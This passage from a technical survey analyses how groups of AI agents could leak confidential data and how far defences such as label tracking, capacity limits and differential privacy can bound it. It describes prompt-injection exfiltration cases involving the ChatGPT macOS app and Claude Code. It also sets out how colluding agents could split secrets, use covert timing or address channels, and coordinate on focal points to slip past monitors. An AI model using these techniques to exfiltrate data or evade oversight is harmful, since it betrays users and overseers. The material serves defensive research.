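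Shim and colleagues then built FlowSeal, which intercepts every attempt to write or share data, however the agent interprets the action. Leakage in their tests fell to between zero and 3.3%. But FlowSeal relies on a separate language model to detect whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, so even zero leakage in tests would not establish an upper bound.

### How FIDES applies labels to an agent

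Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a planner with information-flow control. A planner is ordinary software that decides what the language model sees and passes on the tool calls the model requests. In the simplest version, the planner keeps one label for the whole conversation, the join of the labels on all the messages so far. Nobody can yet trace exactly which messages shaped a model's answer, so each answer and any tool call it contains get this label.

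Before a tool runs, the software applies two rules. An action with serious consequences needs a trusted label, and a message may go out only if its recipients may read everything that went into it. The second rule alone doesn't stop an attacker from hijacking the agent, but it limits what a hijacked agent can disclose, which makes it useful for an upper bound.

With a single label, one untrusted email can block most of what the agent has left to do. FIDES avoids this by keeping such data where the model cannot read it. If a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation has, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose a user wants to send a colleague a summary of three emails:

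1. The planner fetches the emails and stores their text in a variable.
2. The model asks a second, isolated model, which has no tools, to summarise that variable.
3. The planner stores the summary in another variable.
4. The model calls the mail tool with the colleague's address and the name of the summary variable, and the planner fills in the text.

The first model never reads the emails, so an instruction hidden in them cannot change the address or trigger a different tool. The instruction could still spoil the summary, for example by making the second model leave it blank.

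Sometimes the first model's next step depends on what a variable contains. For example, whether it creates a meeting may depend on whether an email requests one. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, and a company may decide that an answer this short is safe to act on even when the email is untrusted.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using 97 tasks and 36 attacks across four simulated settings. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. They succeeded 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off, and never with the rules on. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, which the researchers checked by hand and rejected.) The rules also stopped every attack on the single-label version, so the benefit of variables in this test was that the agent could complete more of its work:

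| Tasks completed with no attack, GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels or rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Single label, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On a simple average of the four settings, the rules cut the share of tasks completed from 84% to 42%, and variables raised it to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over a single label grew from 8 percentage points to 16. The rules were meant to cause some of the failures, since many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rule on trust is meant to prevent.

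The perfect score against attacks depended on the researchers' labels, which marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. One task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, which counted as trusted, and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. But anyone who can send the user money can choose the amount, so in a real bank an attacker might have triggered the password change by sending a large sum.

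### When agents share memory

The tests of FIDES cover one agent at a time. In a group of agents, labels have to persist after the conversation that produced them. Costa and colleagues' model has a rule for this in its shared data store. Anything a tool writes there gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and everything the tool may have read. This rule covers the notebook if both Reader's planner and Publisher's planner follow it.

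Storing data in an agent's memory without its labels can hide where the data came from. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential financial forecast in one session and retrieves it days later for a report. Each session looks harmless alone, and software that discards its labels when a session ends cannot connect the two.

A company also has to decide how much data each label covers. If the notebook has a single label, one customer record makes the whole notebook internal. *AgentKernel* (2026), an operating system design for agents, labels each entry separately and keeps memory private to one agent unless somebody explicitly shares it. Publisher could then fetch the price list and remain free to write to customers. But other software would have to find the price list, because Publisher's model would read every entry if it searched the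 notebook itself.

According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, a write to shared memory may keep or narrow the range of permitted uses but must never silently widen it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares such memory to a distributed database, where the order and timing of updates matter. Publisher could send out an entry that reached it before the entry's label did. It could also send out an entry without its label if just one agent could read entries without their labels and write them back as new.

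### Tracking every input or guessing which mattered

An answer usually depends on only part of what the model has read, so giving it the join of every label is stricter than necessary. Costa and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Siddiqui and others that selects the messages that seem to have influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those alone. The new answer can take a less strict label because the model has not read the other messages this time, although the selection might reveal something about them.

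Other methods keep the original answer and estimate what influenced it. *SafeFlow* (2026) tracks data through groups of agents partly by using language models to interpret events. Its later steps follow fixed rules, but the models can interpret the same events differently on different runs, so the final decision may vary.

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, a program that examines an agent's log after the agent has finished and tries to determine whether text from an untrusted source affected a sensitive action, such as sending an email. It first looks for the text in the action, word for word or in paraphrase. If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have acted the same way if the source had contained something neutral. This second test is for cases such as a web page that leads an agent to use a different tool, where the action may contain none of the page's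 text. NeuroTaint also saves its labels between sessions.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. The source affected the action in 200 of the scenarios, and NeuroTaint caught 187 of these. In ten of the 13 it missed, repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory had left too faint a resemblance to detect. In the other three, the source had changed which action the agent took but left little trace in the action itself. NeuroTaint also raised 16 false alarms, mostly where the output only shared a topic with the source or repeated information the model already had.

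These results are good for an audit, but they are an estimate, not an upper bound. NeuroTaint missed 6.5% of the real cases, and a single missed route could carry all 40,000 customer records, so the undetected leak isn't limited to 6.5% of the records, or 2,600. The rate is also a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed after studying the misses and paraphrasing everything several times. Even an attacker who knew nothing about the program could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 6.5% chance of escaping notice, the chance that at least one of 50 would escape is about 97%.

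Cai and colleagues ran a version of FIDES on the same scenarios, and it missed 92 of the 200 real cases and raised 106 false alarms. This is weak evidence against the claim that label tracking can give a bound, because their version, as they describe it, looked for known paths from a source to a sensitive tool, whereas Costa and colleagues' planner labels everything the model reads. Their version also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests it wasn't working properly there. Its misses across sessions are still a reason to be wary of memory without labels.

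An audit like NeuroTaint's can help test a bound. If it correctly finds customer data in Publisher's outgoing mail, a label was wrong or the software failed to cover some channel.

### Harmless items that are sensitive together

Even perfect tracking can allow a leak if people choose each label by looking at one item alone. Suppose one file links customer numbers to names and another links customer numbers to purchases, and the company labels both files public because neither reveals much by itself. The join of two public labels is public, so Publisher is allowed to send out a list of who bought what.

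Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, call this compositional privacy leakage. In one of their examples, separate agents hold customers' names, their purchases of medical products and their insurance claims. Someone who questions all the agents can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

The researchers built 119 scenarios, each with a sensitive or harmless answer that required information from several agents. The questioner ran on Qwen3-32B and received a correct plan of what to find out, so it did not have to devise one. The defending agents could answer each question or refuse it. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed, and the second is the percentage of harmless ones in which it succeeded.

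| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Reasoning with a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Reasoning with the list and past questions | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Inferring what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
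| Several votes by one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Votes by all agents, with a shared history | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, the Qwen and Gemini agents seem to have protected nothing. The questioner failed against Qwen in 31.1% of both sensitive and harmless scenarios, and the two rates were also equal for Gemini, so the questioner's failures were probably ordinary mistakes. GPT-5 did much better once it could see earlier questions, while Qwen did slightly worse.

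In both voting methods, a single vote to refuse was enough to block an answer. Agents that shared a history refused most of the sensitive questions and answered more of the harmless ones than agents under most other strong defences. Patil and colleagues regard this as the best balance, although on Qwen, having one agent vote several times scored about as well overall.

No defence stopped every leak. Patil and colleagues say that supplying the plan approximates an upper bound on leakage, but a more capable questioner might have succeeded more often with the same plan. To get a real upper bound, the analyst has to assume that the questioner makes no mistakes and that the agents answer anything the software permits. The software therefore needs a fixed rule about combinations of information.

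### The Chinese Wall model

Brewer and Nash published such a rule in 1989. Their Chinese Wall model comes from financial consulting, where a consultant who has seen one bank's confidential files should not see a rival bank's. The firm sorts its files by client and puts competing clients into the same conflict class. Under the reading rule in *The Chinese Wall Policy*, a set of lecture slides, a consultant may open a file if they have already opened one from the same client, or if they have opened none in that client's conflict class. For example, they may start with either of two competing oil companies, but they then cannot open the other's files.

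A second rule lets a consultant write to one client's files only if they cannot read unsanitised information about any other client. Otherwise, someone working for Oil Company A and a bank could copy the oil company's plans into the bank's files, where a consultant to Oil Company B and the same bank might read them. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024) points out that this rule can implicitly revoke a consultant's permission to write.

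The guarantee applies to each reader separately. *Conversion/Preference Games* (2008) quotes Brewer and Nash's theorem that a reader can have access to at most one client's files in each class. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (1992) describes the aim as preventing conflicts of interest for individual consultants. Suppose the office company puts the files of names and purchases in one conflict class. Reader opens the names and Publisher opens the purchases. The model permits both because each has opened only one file in the class. The rule for writing stops them from combining the two in a file that the software controls, but it does not stop them from doing so through a hidden channel.

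An upper bound therefore has to treat the coalition as a single agent with one history. Once Reader opens the names, no member may open the purchases. The history must include earlier sessions and other copies of each agent, because any of them may have left notes. If the agents answer outsiders' questions, the software must also track what each outsider has learned from all the agents combined, and treat outsiders who might be working together as one. Patil and colleagues' agents shared such a history but still voted on whether to answer each question, whereas under the Chinese Wall, a rule would determine when to refuse.

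Counting all four agents as one reader can block useful work, because none of them can use the purchases after Reader has opened the names. The company could give work that needs both files to a separate agent if it can show that this agent cannot pass on what it learns.

Conflict classes can also forbid too much. Lin objected in 1989 that conflicts do not always fall into groups, since two reviewers may each have a conflict with an author but none with each other. A company may want to keep names apart from both purchases and insurance claims, but see no harm in combining purchases with claims. A list of forbidden pairs can allow that combination, which a single conflict class for all three would forbid. The conclusion about John requires all three tables, so forbidding any one pair prevents it, and the company can choose the pair its agents least need to combine.

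## Limiting how much can leak

Labels and rules about combinations still let some information out, but an analyst may be able to limit how much. If Publisher can choose between two harmless newsletters, it can use that choice to tell an accomplice whether a customer is in debt. One such choice reveals at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. If Publisher makes one choice a day and outsiders can observe nothing else, revealing a record of 1,600 unpredictable bits will take at least 1,600 days, or more than four years.

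### The capacity of Publisher's messages

The capacity of a channel is the most information, in bits, that it can carry in a given time. Publisher can send 200 messages a day of up to 500 characters each. With eight bits to a character, the text can carry at most:

200 × 500 × 8 = 800,000 bits a day

If each customer record contains 1,600 bits that an outsider cannot predict, Publisher can send at most 500 complete records a day, so it needs at least 80 days to send all 40,000. Compression or encryption cannot beat this limit, because a day's text can take at most 2^800,000 different forms, while 501 records have 2^801,600 possible values. An outsider could guess the missing part, but the chance of getting all 501 records right is at most 1 in 2^1,600.

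The calculation should count only the bits in a record that an outsider can't predict, not its size on disk. Suppose each record takes up 4,000 bits, mostly headings and other text that an outsider could guess. Dividing the number of bits that can leak each day by 4,000 would give 200 records, which is too low to be an upper bound. An outsider who already has a list of names and addresses needs even fewer bits to complete each record, so the analyst should assume the outsider is well informed.

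The limit of 500 applies only to complete records. Publisher could instead answer 20 yes-or-no questions about every customer, and Schroeder de Witt warns that agents may choose the few bits that do the most harm.

### Everything the recipients can observe

Recipients may also learn something from when a message arrives and who receives it. Suppose Publisher can write only to 1,024 approved subscribers, who might compare what they receive, and that they can see arrival times to the nearest second. The capacities are then as follows, rounded up:

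| What recipients can observe | Most bits per day |
|---|---|
| Text of 200 full-length messages | 800,000 |
| Choice of subscriber for each message | 2,000 |
| Second at which each message arrives | 3,280 |
| Sending shorter or fewer messages | 2 |
| Total | 805,282 |

The total is enough for 503 complete records, so the extra channels matter little here. They would matter much more if Publisher could type any address. An accomplice who controls a mail domain can receive mail sent to any address at that domain, so Publisher could encode stolen data in the address. Addresses of up to 250 eight-bit characters would add 400,000 bits a day, enough for another 250 records.

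Attackers have used addresses this way, and a limit on message text would not have stopped them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack that made the ChatGPT app for macOS load an invisible image from a web address containing the user's data. In another attack, hidden instructions made Claude Code, a programming agent, put secrets in the name of a server and then `ping` that server. Looking up the name sent the secrets to the attacker.

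The software that enforces the limit must also count in bits. If it counts characters but accepts any Unicode character, one character can carry about 20 bits, which raises the text capacity to about 2 million bits a day. The company can remove some of the other channels by sending all mail in one batch at a fixed time, in an order that Publisher doesn't control. The total still leaves out any hidden channel the analyst missed.

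### A secret split between two agents

Suppose the company adds a second publisher with the same limits. Each day, recipients see one of at most 2^800,000 possible texts from each publisher, and so one of at most 2^1,600,000 possible combinations from the two. The text capacities therefore add up to 1.6 million bits a day, however closely the agents cooperate.

Adding up the leakage measured for each agent can understate the total, because two messages that reveal nothing separately can reveal a secret together. Suppose Reader wants to leak the four binary digits 1011. It picks a random key, say 0110, and compares the two digit by digit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, which gives 1101. Reader passes the key to Publisher and the result to the second publisher, and each mails out what it has.

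The key alone reveals nothing about the secret, because Reader chose it at random. The result alone reveals nothing either, because each of the 16 possible secrets would produce 1101 with some equally likely key. But anyone who has both can compare them in the same way and recover 1011. A tester who examines each publisher separately will correctly measure zero leakage from each, even though together they leak all four bits. The bound based on capacities still holds, because two four-bit messages can carry eight bits, which is more than the four that leak.

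The same method works on a secret of any length. If Reader splits whole records this way, the outsider needs two bits of mail for each bit of secret, so the two publishers can leak only 500 records a day between them. They could leak 1,000 by each sending different records directly, but a monitor could then find customer data in one agent's mail.

### Measuring leakage by how much it helps a guesser

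Quantitative information flow is the study of how much a system's outputs reveal about its secrets. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, represent a system as a table with a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible output. Each cell gives the probability of that output if that is the secret. One common measure, min-entropy leakage, compares the chances of guessing the secret in one attempt before and after seeing the output:

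leakage = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before)

In the example, the outsider has a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly before seeing any mail. The chance is still 1 in 16 after seeing either publisher's message alone, so the leakage is log₂ 1, or zero. After seeing both, the outsider is certain, and the leakage is log₂ 16, or four bits. Related measures allow the outsider several guesses, or give partial credit for a partly correct one.

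Min-capacity is the highest min-entropy leakage over all starting probabilities of the secrets. It is also zero for each publisher, because neither message alone depends on the secret. So the separate figures are not safe to add, even when each is a worst case over all starting probabilities. Min-capacity measures the agent's behavior as given in the table, whereas the message capacity covers anything the agent could do within its limits.

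Exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because a group's table has as many columns as its members' column counts multiplied together. Publisher's table alone would need 2^800,000 columns. Researchers have therefore looked for bounds that use only the members' separate tables. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018) credits Espinoza and Smith with early bounds on the min-capacity of combined channels. Kawamoto and colleagues extend such results to the other measures.

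Kawamoto and colleagues assume that the channels are independent once the secret is fixed, so that for someone who knows the secret, one channel's output gives no further information about the other's. Under this assumption, the min-capacity of a pair of channels is at most the sum of their individual min-capacities. The split secret violates this assumption, because anyone who knows the secret and the key can work out the other message exactly.

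Two agents that have ever shared a notebook could have stored a list of random keys in it for later use. An analyst who wants to add up min-capacities must therefore show that the agents share no random numbers, which is much harder than enforcing a limit on their messages.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a set of answers can reveal about any one person. It suits agents that need statistics rather than individual records. Suppose the office company adds three analyst agents that report figures such as the number of customers in debt. The agents cannot open the records. Software they do not control calculates each figure and adds random noise before an agent sees it.

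Zhang and He (2023), in *DProvDB*, give the standard definition. Take any two databases, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record, and any set of possible answers. The software satisfies differential privacy if:

P(answer in the set, given *D*) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in the set, given *D*′) + δ

The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any answer, and δ is a small allowance for cases that break this limit. If ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, the record can multiply that probability by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. An outsider who knows every other record and thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain customer is in debt could raise that estimate to at most 15.5%.

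Two properties make differential privacy useful against hostile agents. The first is that an agent can't increase the privacy loss by processing a noisy answer, unless it uses more information from the database, so the company doesn't have to predict what the agent will do with the answer or whom it will tell.

The second is the composition rule. If software produces two answers with independent noise and budgets ε₁ and ε₂, the privacy loss from releasing both is at most ε₁ + ε₂. The software can keep a running total and refuse further questions when the total reaches the limit.

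### Three agents with noisy answers

If each analyst agent has its own budget of 0.5, the company also needs to know what the three could learn by pooling their answers. Zhang and He designed DProvDB, a system that answers questions about a database, for the similar case of several human analysts who have a legal duty not to share answers but might do so anyway. They put the pooled loss between the largest individual loss and the sum:

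0.5 ≤ pooled ε ≤ 1.5

The combined loss is at least 0.5 if one agent's answers already cause that much. The composition rule gives the upper figure of 1.5, at which the outsider could raise the 10% estimate to about 33%.

Adding independent noise to each answer is wasteful when agents ask the same question. If the software gives three agents noisy counts of 4,012, 3,991 and 4,003, the agents can average them to get 4,002, which is likely to be closer to the true count. The company has then used three budgets to tell each agent roughly the same thing.

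DProvDB instead bases every agent's answer on a single noisy one:

1. It calculates the true figure and adds enough noise for the largest budget that any agent has requested.
2. It gives that noisy answer to the agent with the largest budget.
3. For an agent with a smaller budget, it adds further noise to the same noisy answer.

Every agent's copy comes from the first noisy answer, so comparing copies cannot reveal more about the database than that answer does. The pooled loss is therefore at most that answer's budget, 0.5 in this case. All three agents would receive the same number. If one had a budget of 0.3, it would receive a noisier version, and the pooled loss would still be at most 0.5.

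If an agent later needs a more accurate figure and requests a budget of 0.7, DProvDB makes a new noisy answer with the extra 0.2, combines it with the old one, and raises the pooled limit to 0.7. The combined answer is a little less accurate than one made with 0.7 from the start. Each table of statistics needs its own shared answer, so budgets for different tables still add up, and DProvDB enforces an overall limit. In a test with six analysts, the shared method allowed roughly two to four times as many questions to be answered as independent noise did under the same overall limit.

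### Why the noise must be independent or shared

Zhang and He's definition of privacy for several analysts restricts only what each analyst receives, so the upper figure of 1.5 does not follow from it. Suppose software gives one agent a random binary digit, and gives another a digit that shows whether a customer is in debt, combined with the first digit as in the split secret. Each agent's digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the customer's finances, so each agent has a privacy loss of zero. Together the agents can work out whether the customer is in debt, so no finite ε covers the pair, even though their separate losses add up to zero.

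A less contrived mistake can do the same damage. Suppose the true count is 4,000, and the software adds 12 for one agent and subtracts 12 for another. Each answer has a properly random error, but the two answers average to exactly 4,000.

| How the software disturbs three answers with ε = 0.5 each | Upper bound on pooled ε |
|---|---|
| Independent noise for each agent | 1.5 |
| Any further noise added to one shared noisy answer | 0.5 |
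| Noise related in some unknown way | None |

DProvDB avoids the problem because it uses only the first two methods. But an analyst who knows only that each agent's answers satisfy ε = 0.5 cannot conclude that the pooled loss is at most 1.5.

The same condition applies to Zhang and He's bound for an attacker who compromises only some of the analysts. If at most *t* can collude, the bound on the loss is the sum of the *t* largest budgets, which is 1.0 for two of the three agents. In the random-digits example, that sum would be zero, but the two agents would still learn the secret. Assuming fewer colluders doesn't improve on the shared answer either, because the attacker may have compromised the agent with the largest budget.

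Zhang and He find that assumptions about who can collude can be useful. If the agents form groups that cannot share answers, the company can give each group the full budget. But if two groups each have a budget of 0.5, with independent noise, and can share answers after all, the pooled loss could rise to 1.0.

### Many harmless-looking answers

Adding noise works for counts, but agents mostly answer in words. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who splits a forbidden question into smaller, harmless-looking ones. The attacker uses one language model to write these questions, put them to a more capable model protected by filters, and combine the answers.

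They tested the attack on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. To score it, they compared the probability that the attacking model gave to the correct option before and after:

leakage = after × log(after ÷ before)

With base-2 logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores 2.85 bits, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores only 0.03 bits. The probability grows ninefold in both cases, but in the second the attacker is still almost certainly wrong.

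With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions averaged a score of 0.95. PAIR, an established method that tries to get a model to answer the whole forbidden question, averaged 0.43. Splitting also triggered the filters less often, 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR. The advantage on chemistry was smaller, and with Mistral it could have been chance.

To get an upper bound, Glukhov and colleagues assume that software limits the expected leakage from any single answer to ε bits, whatever the attacker asks or already believes. (This ε measures information about a forbidden answer, and is not a differential privacy budget.) They prove that *k* answers then leak at most:

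*k*ε + a term for the dependence between answers

The second term is zero if the answers are independent once the forbidden fact is fixed, or if that fact fully determines them. A bound for agents that may cooperate has to include it. In the split secret, *k*ε is zero and the dependence between the two messages accounts for all four bits.

An outsider can spread questions across agents and accounts, so *k* has to count the answers from all of them. If ε is 0.01, 100 answers from each of three agents could leak 3 bits, plus whatever dependence between the answers adds. The theorem also assumes the questions are fixed in advance, but an attacker can base later questions on earlier answers, as the researchers' own attack allows.

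### The cost in usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues propose enforcing the limit by withholding answers at random. The software returns the model's answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns nothing:

*t* = ε ÷ the most that any single answer could leak

If that quotient is more than 1, the software always answers. Suppose the worst answer could leak 2 bits, and the company wants 100 answers to leak no more than 1 bit in total, ignoring dependence. Then ε is 0.01 and *t* is 0.005, so the software answers one question in 200. The expected usefulness of each reply falls to 0.5% of what it was, for honest users as much as for attackers. Repeating a question does not get around the limit, because each attempt counts towards *k*.

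Other filters might withhold less from honest users, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that every filter with such a limit reduces what those users can learn to some extent. An honest user can learn a lot only if the question is different enough from the forbidden ones, or if the answer makes an attacker more confident of something permitted. A chemist whose legitimate question overlaps heavily with a question about weapons will therefore get little help.

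The larger practical difficulty is finding the most that a single answer could leak. This maximum is taken over every question and every set of beliefs an attacker might hold, so testing a language model gives only a lower bound on it. The analyst could use the length of the answer as an upper bound, but 500 eight-bit characters can carry 4,000 bits. With ε at 0.01, the software could then answer only about one question in 400,000. The method is more promising where the software restricts answers to a few fixed options.

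### Agents that work in sequence

Later work looks specifically at groups of agents. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, says that leaks from combined answers are the outcome most specific to agents and the one that step-by-step controls address least. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) gives one of the few formal bounds. It considers a line of *N* agents, each with its own secret. Each agent passes its output to the next, and an outsider sees only the last agent's output.

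Suppose agent *i*'s output reveals at most ε_i bits, on average, about that agent's own secret. If the secrets are independent of one another, Asif and Amiri prove that the final output reveals at most this much about all of them together:

2^(*N* − 1) ε₁ + 2^(*N* − 2) ε₂ + … + ε_*N*

For five agents at 1 bit each, the bound is 31 bits. The paper concludes that leaks by early agents matter exponentially more than leaks by later ones.

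That conclusion looks too strong, because Asif and Amiri's assumptions seem to support a much lower bound. One step in their proof shows that, once an agent's own secret is known, its output can reveal no more about the earlier secrets than its input did. Each agent therefore adds at most ε_i to the total, so five agents with a limit of 1 bit each can leak at most 5 bits. Asif and Amiri report that leakage grew with the number of agents in their experiments, but it would also grow if each agent's leakage were simply added to the total.

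Neither figure holds if two agents share a random key. The first agent could encrypt its secret with the key and pass the result to the second, which could decrypt the secret and publish it. If the key is the second agent's secret, each agent's output reveals nothing about its own secret, but the final output is the first agent's secret in full. The proof excludes this case with the assumption that an agent's output cannot depend on the secrets of later agents.

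Asif and Amiri try to keep each ε_i small by penalising leakage during training. They estimate the leakage by using a neural network to distinguish real pairs of outputs and secrets from shuffled pairs. If the network misses a pattern, the estimate is too low, so it is not an upper bound. Software that caps everything the outsider can observe, including the last agent's output, at a total of 100 bits would limit the leak from the whole line to 100 bits, even if the agents shared keys.

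## Turning a limit on information into a limit on harm

Suppose the company limits everything Publisher's recipients can observe to 40,000 bits a day, down from about 800,000. Each record contains 1,600 unpredictable bits, so Publisher can then leak only 25 full records a day. But if the records show whether each customer has a particular disease, 40,000 bits are enough to leak that fact about all 40,000 customers.

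Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on information need not limit harm. There is no reason to expect an ordinary program that leaks data to leak the most damaging part first, but an agent that can reason about consequences may work out which fact would do the most damage and use the whole channel to send it. He calls this the strategic confinement problem, after Lampson's confinement problem.

### One fact about every customer

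To leak the diagnoses, Publisher and the recipient need the same list of customers in the same order. A recipient who has bought a marketing list could sort it alphabetically. Publisher then sends 40,000 binary digits, 1 for each customer who has the disease and 0 for each who does not.

If only 2% of customers have the disease, most of the digits are zeros, so Publisher can compress them. An ideal code needs this many bits per customer, on average:

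−0.02 × log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 × log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.1414

For 40,000 customers, that comes to about 5,660 bits, or a seventh of the daily limit.

| What the recipient learns | Bits needed | Days at 40,000 bits a day | Days at 400 bits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40,000 full records | 64,000,000 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| A 30-bit account number for every customer | 1,200,000 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Every customer's diagnosis, with the ideal code | 5,660 | 1 | 15 |
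| The name of one customer with the disease | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| The diagnosis of one customer chosen in advance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the limit were a hundred times stricter, stealing the account numbers would take more than eight years instead of a month, which would give the company time to notice. The stricter limit would not protect a politician whose diagnosis alone is worth leaking. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary limits on capacity work well when the harm is spread over many bits.

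Two leaks of the same size can also do very different amounts of harm. Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2016), in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, describe a bank that asks callers for their mother's maiden name. A customer who mentions that name in a blog post helps a thief get into her account, but mentioning her grandmother's maiden name is probably harmless. They propose judging a leak by whether it gives an attacker a strategy that is sure to succeed. An upper bound on harm must also count leaks that only make success more likely, such as by raising its chance from 1% to 50%. The bank could also keep the leak from helping the thief by no longer accepting maiden names as proof of identity.

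### Agreeing without a message

The recipient also has to know what Publisher's digits mean. If the two cannot discuss this in advance, Publisher may have to use some of the channel to explain the code, unless one choice of code is obvious to both.

Suppose a payment goes through only if Payer and Approver, without seeing each other's choice, name the same one of 1,024 suppliers. If they choose at random, they will match about once in 1,024 attempts. Payer could guarantee a match by telling Approver its choice, which takes 10 bits because 2^10 is 1,024. But if one supplier is an obvious choice to both, such as the first on the list, they can match without a message.

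In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling described these obvious choices, now called focal points or Schelling points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they pick the same number from 1 to 100. People often pick 1, 50 or 100, so they match much more often than they would by chance.

When no scheme is the obvious choice, a small signal may be enough for agents to coordinate. In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced the correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a recommendation and does best to follow it as long as the others follow theirs. Drivers at a traffic light are a familiar example. Two agents that both know the same two schemes need only one bit to settle on one of them, and that bit can come from an outside source, such as a change in a public price that both can see.

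Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on multiple-choice questions that other researchers had given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to coordinate without communicating, the main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where cultural knowledge mattered more. Models from the same family agreed more often than a mixed group. More reasoning did not help, and one model often settled on the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Two agents with that habit would coordinate very well if they saw the same list. But the questions were harmless, so the results do not show that agents would agree on which secret to leak.

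### When a limit on bits does limit harm

According to Schroeder de Witt, an analyst can infer a limit on harm from a limit on capacity only after establishing at least one of these conditions:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and recipient have too little in common for a harmful fact to stand out to both.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is the average number of bits an ideal code needs to convey it.

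Good behaviour in tests cannot prove that a language model is not strategic, and nobody has a complete specification to check it against. The company could replace Publisher with a simple program that fills in a template. If it keeps a language model, an attacker could supply the strategy, for example by hiding in a customer record an instruction to add a space to the next newsletter if a certain customer is ill. Even a program with no strategy might leak the worst possible bit by accident, which is less likely, but an upper bound has to allow for it.

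It is also hard to show that the sender and recipient have too little in common to arrive at the same code independently. The company could use models from different families and shuffle the lists it gives them, but agents can undo the shuffling by sorting the names alphabetically. An overseer could pose as the recipient to find out whether a code exists, but Schroeder de Witt points out that this test fails if the agents can authenticate each other's messages. An outsider who can get text into the office doesn't need a focal point, because the text can spell out the code, and the 40,000-bit limit applies only to information going out.

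Capacity is the only condition that software can enforce regardless of what the agents intend, but the limit may have to be extremely low. If the recipient knows only that 2% of customers have the disease, the entropy of one customer's diagnosis is 0.14 bits, so a single yes-or-no choice is already too much. Setting the limit slightly below the entropy is not enough either. With 5,000 bits instead of 5,660, Publisher could still send the diagnoses of about 35,000 customers. Schroeder de Witt says that the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact, which for a strategic sender means removing the channel. The company could do this for a newsletter if staff wrote it and Publisher had no control over its wording, timing or recipients.

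### How much a few bits can improve a guess

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, offer a partial answer to the strategic argument. Their measure, maximal leakage, limits how much a message can help someone guess any fact about the secret, even if the attacker chooses the fact after seeing the message. If the maximal leakage is ℓ bits:

chance of guessing correctly after the message ≤ 2^ℓ × best chance before it

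If every secret is possible, maximal leakage equals min-capacity. A channel with 2^ℓ possible messages leaks at most ℓ bits by this measure, however the sender chooses among them.

Suppose the records contain a random 40-bit password and Publisher can send only 20 bits. An outsider's chance of guessing the password in one attempt rises from 1 in 2^40 to at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. This limit holds even if Publisher knows that the password is the most damaging secret in the records. The same method gives no useful limit for a diagnosis that the outsider can already guess correctly 98% of the time by saying "no", because even doubling that chance gives a limit above 100%.

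The usual measure of a noisy channel is Shannon capacity, which counts only what the recipient can reconstruct reliably. Issa and colleagues show that Shannon capacity can understate leakage. Suppose a channel delivers a binary digit correctly 60% of the time. Its Shannon capacity is about 0.03 bits, which in the formula above would limit a guess about a 50-50 fact to a 51% chance of success. The true chance is 60%, which is the limit the formula gives when it uses the channel's maximal leakage of 0.26 bits.

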